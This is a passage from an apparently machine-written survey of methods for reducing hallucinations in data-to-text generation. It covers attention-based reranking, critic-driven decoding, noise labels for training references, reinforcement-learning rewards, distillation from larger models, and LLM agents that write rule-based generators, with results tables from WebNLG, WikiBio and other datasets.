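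- Just after the network copies a word from the input, its lowest layer puts almost all its attention on that word. SEA-GUIDE treats a weight above 0.9 as a definite mention of the slot.
- Just before the network paraphrases a value, its lower layers focus on that value. For example, they focus on the rating "poor" when the network is about to write "distasteful". An average weight above 0.4 counts as a provisional mention.
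- When the network is about to end the text, it often attends to a slot that it has left out. One question about multiplayer games omitted the platform, and "Xbox" had a high weight at the end. An average weight above 0.1 at this point cancels a provisional mention.

The researchers set these thresholds on ViGGO, partly by looking at the slot checker's results. They kept the same settings for E2E and MultiWOZ, so the low error rates there are better evidence than those on ViGGO. SEA-GUIDE fails most often on yes/no slots. In one example, the input listed the game *RollerCoaster Tycoon* as running on Linux but not available on Steam or for the Mac. The generated text described it as unavailable on all three, and SEA-GUIDE missed the error.

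Both rerankers favour texts that express more slots, so they do not reduce errors by choosing texts that leave information out. But they do little to reduce invented content. The slot checker does not count additions, and Juraska and Walker see no reason why attention to the input should reveal text unrelated to it.

### Checking each word

A reranker also can't help when every candidate contains the same mistake. Lango and Dušek (2023), in *Critic-Driven Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in Data-to-text Generation*, check the text after every word instead. Their "critic" is a classifier that reads the data and the text so far and estimates the probability that the two match. Let $c$ stand for a match. By the rules of conditional probability, the probability of the next word $y_i$, given that the text matches the data, is

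$$P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x, c) = \frac{P(c \mid y_{\le i}, x)\; P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)}{P(c \mid y_{<i}, x)}$$

The denominator is the same for every possible next word, so the program can ignore it. In practice, it picks the word with the highest value of

$$\lambda \ln P(c \mid y_{\le i}, x) + \ln P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the influence of the critic. For WebNLG, Lango and Dušek set it to 0.25.

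Suppose that after "x is an affordable", the generator gives "Norwegian" a probability of 0.5 and "Italian" 0.4, while the critic gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The combined scores, before taking logarithms, are $0.5 \times 0.1^{0.25} = 0.28$ and $0.4 \times 0.9^{0.25} = 0.39$, so the program writes "Italian", the correct word. But if the generator gives "Norwegian" 0.8 and "Italian" 0.15, the scores are 0.45 and 0.15 and the error remains. A higher $\lambda$ would correct it but also give more weight to the critic's mistakes.

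The critic is trained on the generator's existing training data. The beginnings of the reference texts are the correct examples, and the researchers create incorrect ones by changing words. For instance, a reference about the ship A-Rosa Luna gives the correct beginning "The A-Rosa Luna" and the incorrect "The A-Rosa operated". The critic is unreliable when the text is only a few words long, so its weight increases over the first five words. To save time, it checks only the generator's five most probable words at each step.

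Five experts compared texts for 100 WebNLG inputs without knowing which system had produced each text. The generator was BART, a pretrained network that was fine-tuned on WebNLG. The first column of numbers shows the share of texts with a major hallucination, meaning a fact that the data do not support.

| Source of the critic's incorrect examples | Major hallucination | Omission |
|---|---|---|
| (BART without a critic) | 40% | 25% |
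| Random words from other texts | 30% | 20% |
| Random words and whole sentences | 29% | 27% |
| Likely next words from a general language model | 29% | 23% |
| Likely next words from the fine-tuned BART | 37% | 26% |

With 100 texts per system, a difference of ten percentage points could be due to chance. However, three of the critics had a similar effect, and on the full test set an entailment measure rose significantly with the second critic, from 0.841 to 0.868. The texts did not get shorter. The first critic changed about two thirds of them, adding 4.5 words and removing 4.6 on average. The experts had no part in training the critics, so their ratings are an independent test.

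The critic trained on BART's own likely words hardly helped, although those words seem the most relevant mistakes to learn from. This may be because such training teaches the critic to reject true statements. In one of Lango and Dušek's examples, "The A-Rosa Luna is 125.8m" counts as incorrect because the reference mentions the engine first, even though the ship is 125.8 metres long.

Even with the best critics, 29% of the texts had a major hallucination. The critic can choose only among the words the generator proposes, and it slows down text generation. It also needs the generator's word probabilities, so it won't work with a commercial model that returns only the finished text.

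### Labelling the noise in training texts

Correcting divergent references takes a lot of work, and deleting them can leave too little to train on. *Controlled Hallucinations* (Filippova, 2020) keeps every reference and, during training, begins each input with one of five labels for how much unsupported content its reference contains. When the network generates new text, its input always begins with the label for the least unsupported content.

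The label requires an estimate of how much of a reference $y$ the table $x$ fails to support. Filippova tried two methods. The simpler one is the share of the reference's words that do not occur in the table:

$$hal_{WO}(x, y) = 1 - \frac{|W_y \cap W_x|}{|W_y|}$$

where $W_x$ and $W_y$ are the sets of words in the table and the reference. The other method compares two networks, one that reads the table and one that has learned only from the reference texts. Suppose a table gives someone's profession as writer but no nationality, and the reference says "is a french writer". After "is a", the network with the table expects "writer", while the one without it reserves some probability for a nationality. If the uninformed network gives the actual next word a higher probability, the word probably doesn't come from the table. The score is the share of such words among all $|y|$ words in the reference:

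$$hal_{LM}(x, y) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \left[\hat{y}_t \neq y_t \;\text{and}\; p_{LM}(y_t) > p_{LM_x}(y_t)\right]$$

Here $\hat{y}_t$ is the word that the informed network would have chosen, and the bracket equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

The second method, which compares networks, can allow for inferences. One reference calls Ozren Nedoklan a "footballer and manager", though his table lists no occupation. Word overlap penalises this description, but the network comparison does not, because the table gives his clubs and his years as a manager.

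People rated sentences for 200 WikiBio tables, with three ratings per sentence.

| Training | Faithful | Faithful or mostly faithful | Table cells expressed | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 51% | 67% | 4.5 | 41.0 |
| Label from word overlap | 76% | 82% | 4.3 | 36.5 |
| Label from two networks | 66% | 80% | 4.5 | 36.1 |

The label based on two networks raised faithfulness by 15 percentage points, and the sentences still expressed as many table cells as before. The label based on word overlap did better on the strict rating, but some of its gain may come from expressing less content, since its sentences were slightly shorter and covered fewer cells than those from the two-network version. Training only on the cleanest 20% of the references worked much worse, with a BLEU score of 31.9 and lower coverage of the content. The human ratings matter because PARENT, the automatic measure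 that Filippova used, itself rewards word overlap with the table.

*Generating Faithful Text From a Knowledge Graph with Noisy Reference Text* (2023) uses the same kind of label for triples. It measures the noise with BARTScore, a score from a pretrained network, and combines the label with contrastive training, which treats the references as good examples. Without the label, the network would therefore still learn from the hallucinations in them.

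### Labelling individual words

A single label for a whole reference cannot distinguish the parts the table supports from the parts it doesn't. In WikiBio, the reference for the cyclist Kian Emadi reads "kian emadi (born 29 july 1992) is a british track cyclist". His table supports the name and the sport, but not the birth date or the nationality. *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (Rebuffel, Roberti and colleagues, 2021) therefore labels each word as supported or unsupported.

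A noun, adjective or number scores 1 if it appears in the table. Otherwise, its score depends on how often it accompanies one of the table's entries elsewhere in the dataset. If that count $n$ is above a minimum $m$, and $M$ is the highest count of any word with that entry, the score is

$$\left(\frac{n - m}{M - m}\right)^2$$

The program then averages the scores within each phrase that expresses one idea, such as "born 29 july 1992", and compares the average with a threshold to reach a single verdict on the phrase.

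The network has three parallel decoders, for content, hallucination and fluency. In "Giuseppe Mariani was an Italian art director", the table supports everything except "Italian". In training, the content and fluency decoders each have a weight of 0.5 for supported words, and the hallucination decoder has a weight of zero. For "Italian", the hallucination decoder replaces the content decoder. When the network generates new text, the user can set the hallucination decoder's weight to zero, which should keep out unsupported words like "Italian" without losing information from the table.

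Rebuffel and colleagues report that their method reduced hallucinations on WikiBio without a loss of fluency, according to automatic measures and human judges. They also tested it on ToTTo, training on the original Wikipedia sentences and evaluating against the versions that annotators corrected.

### Rewarding supported text

Reinforcement learning lets a network practise on its own texts instead of imitating references. A program scores each text, and training makes high-scoring texts more probable. In a common version, called self-critical training, the network draws a random text $y$ and also produces the text $\hat{y}$ that it would normally output. Training then increases

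$$\left(r(y) - r(\hat{y})\right) \log p(y \mid x)$$

where $r$ is the reward. If the random text scores higher than the usual one, its words become more likely, and if it scores lower, they become less likely.

Rebuffel and colleagues used a variant of PARENT as the reward in earlier work, and they describe a reward by Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata that adds up scores for how well each word fits the table. They criticize such methods mainly for giving the network one reward for the whole text. If the sentence about Emadi scores well, "british" becomes more probable along with "track", although the table supports only "track".

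As a reward, the standard version of PARENT would give credit for "british" here, because the word is in the reference. Rewarding the share of facts that are correct avoids this, but the reward must also include coverage, or the network can learn to generate very little text. Once a network has trained on a measure, a higher score may only mean that it has learned to exploit the measure's weaknesses, so it also needs to be tested by human judges or a different kind of checker.

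### Training a small model on a larger model's texts

When a task has no reference texts, a larger model can write them. Song and colleagues tried this in 2026 on the five tasks from QUINTD, using Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the large model on WebNLG, then had it write texts for 100 real inputs per task and trained the small model on those texts. This is a form of knowledge distillation, in which one model learns from another's output.

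Even the large model makes errors on long inputs, so Song and colleagues also created simpler inputs. An ice hockey record has eight blocks of data, such as the teams and the score, which can form 255 subsets. The large model wrote a text for every subset, which turned 100 games into 25,500 training examples. The researchers also swapped values between records, which should discourage the small model from relying on typical values. A mixture of the two methods worked better overall than collecting 500 real inputs per task.

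The table shows how many errors GPT-5.1 counted per text. The last column gives the judge's estimate of how much of the important content the small model's texts covered before and after distillation.

| Task | GPT-4.1 | Small model, prompted | Small model, fine-tuned on WebNLG | Small model, distilled | Content covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata | 0.12 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 91% → 93% |
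| Ice hockey | 0.37 | 1.38 | 1.49 | 0.03 | 74% → 77% |
| Weather | 0.76 | 6.10 | 16.66 | 2.01 | 46% → 40% |
| Phones | 1.05 | 1.22 | 2.16 | 0.65 | 60% → 75% |
| Health charts | 0.53 | 2.11 | 2.61 | 0.36 | 50% → 49% |

The distilled model made fewer errors than GPT-4.1 on every task except weather, mostly because it added fewer unsupported facts. In 100 phone descriptions, GPT-4.1 contradicted the data once but added about one unsupported fact per text. The distilled model contradicted the data eight times but added half as many unsupported facts. This suggests that it learned from the larger model to add fewer unsupported facts rather than to understand the data better.

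Fine-tuning on WebNLG alone increased the number of errors per weather forecast, mostly because the forecasts became longer. Their average length grew from 126 to 767 tokens, while errors per 100 tokens fell from 4.8 to 2.2. The share of forecasts with at least one error also fell slightly, from 99% to 96%. On a sample of 12 inputs, though, human annotators counted fewer errors per forecast after fine-tuning (3.42) than before (3.89). Models trained on WebNLG learn to express every fact in their input, so the model may have listed the readings one by one. The long forecasts were still worse for readers, since they covered only 29% of the important content.

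Most of the improvement from distillation did not come from leaving out data. Coverage rose clearly for phones and slightly for Wikidata and ice hockey. It fell for weather, but by much less than the errors did. The distilled model still handles weather data poorly. One of its forecasts gives the temperature on 4 January as 7.46°C with overcast skies, but the data list that reading for the evening of 3 January.

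Song and colleagues used the judge's error counts to choose the best version of the model for each task, though they did not use the judge in training. This makes the distilled model look somewhat better than it is. With the same recipe for all five tasks, it would have made 4.47 errors per weather forecast and 0.87 per phone description, and it would still have beaten GPT-4.1 on four tasks. A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also found far fewer errors after distillation, but it did not assess GPT-4.1.

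Human annotators confirmed the improvement over the prompted small model. On 60 inputs, they found an average of 0.77 errors per text, compared with 1.98 for the prompted small model and 0.79 for the large model. The annotators, who worked on the project, did not check GPT-4.1's texts. The correlation between their averages and GPT-5.1's ranged from 0.73 for ice hockey to 0.94 for phones and weather. Each correlation is based on only four systems, so even 0.94 could be a coincidence, but the agreement across all five tasks is reassuring.

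### Language models that write the rules

A rule-based program cannot insert facts imperfectly learned in training, but someone has to write its rules. Lango and Dušek (2025), in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, used language models to write them. Their method needs a collection of triples but no reference texts, and divides the work among several agents, which are language models with different instructions.

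1. A test engineer invents sample inputs until at least three tests cover every type of relation in the data, such as "birthplace".
2. A software architect designs the program as a list of functions.
3. A software engineer writes the functions in Python, one at a time.
4. The computer runs the program on the tests, and Llama 3.3 decides whether each text expresses the triples correctly.
5. A code analyst reads the failures and decides whether to rewrite certain functions or start again with a new design.

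The cycle continues until the program passes every test, up to a limit of 25 rounds (10 for GPT-4.1). The finished programs average 168 lines and run without a language model. They typically group the triples by subject, turn each group into a clause, and polish the sentence.

Six experts checked texts for 100 WebNLG inputs. Minor hallucinations are mostly misspelled names.

| System | Major hallucination | Minor hallucination | Omission | Hard to read or ungrammatical |
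|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, fine-tuned | 40% | 22% | 25% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 5% | 7% | 6% | 22% |
| Program written by GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 6% | 19% |

BART's figures are identical to those in Lango and Dušek's study of critics, so they presumably come from the same annotations. If so, the critic reduced BART's major hallucinations from 40% to 30%, while replacing BART with a prompted language model reduced them to 5%. The program produced even fewer, and it left out no more facts than Llama 3.3.

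Even with no hallucinations found in 100 texts, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. Llama 3.3, which judged the whole test set, reported additions in 2.9% of the program's texts and omissions in 11.1%. Because the same model had also decided which tests the programs passed, its verdicts are weaker evidence than the experts'.

The judge also has biases. On a different set of triples, it reported additions in 3.4% of the program's texts when the facts were true and in 6.9% when the researchers had swapped the names. The program cannot tell true facts from false ones, so the judge may have counted statements as additions because they contradicted what it had learned in training. Swapped names could also have made some sentences confusing. Either effect may have inflated the rise from 2.7% to 20.9% in Llama 3.3's own texts.

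Programs are easy to inspect and repair. Two software engineers, given 25 texts with one word highlighted in each, took 9.6 seconds on average to find the line of code responsible for the word. They also corrected every omission the experts had found, nearly always within five minutes. The program took 7 seconds to process the whole WebNLG test set on an ordinary processor, while BART took 249 seconds on a graphics card.

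### What rules give up

Lango and Dušek needed a separate program of this kind for each WebNLG category, and each program can handle only the relation types in the data used to build it. A prompted language model can at least attempt a new relation. Some programs also crashed on other test sets because the dates had a different format.

Fluency depends on the data too. On WebNLG, the judge rated 73% of the program's texts and 75% of Llama 3.3's as grammatical, and the experts' ratings were similar. But on the other set of true facts, the program scored 73% and Llama 3.3 scored 98%. The quality of the rules also depends on the model that writes them. The judge found more additions and omissions in texts from the program Llama 3.3 wrote than in texts from the one GPT-4.1 wrote.

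The larger restriction is that these programs only put a short list of facts into words. They do not choose a few important records from hundreds, summarise five days of weather or decide when a basketball team "edged" its opponent. Programmers can write rules for such choices, but the results can be stiff, as in the template systems for basketball. Agents might write better rules, but they would need a way to test whether a report is worth reading as well as whether it is correct.
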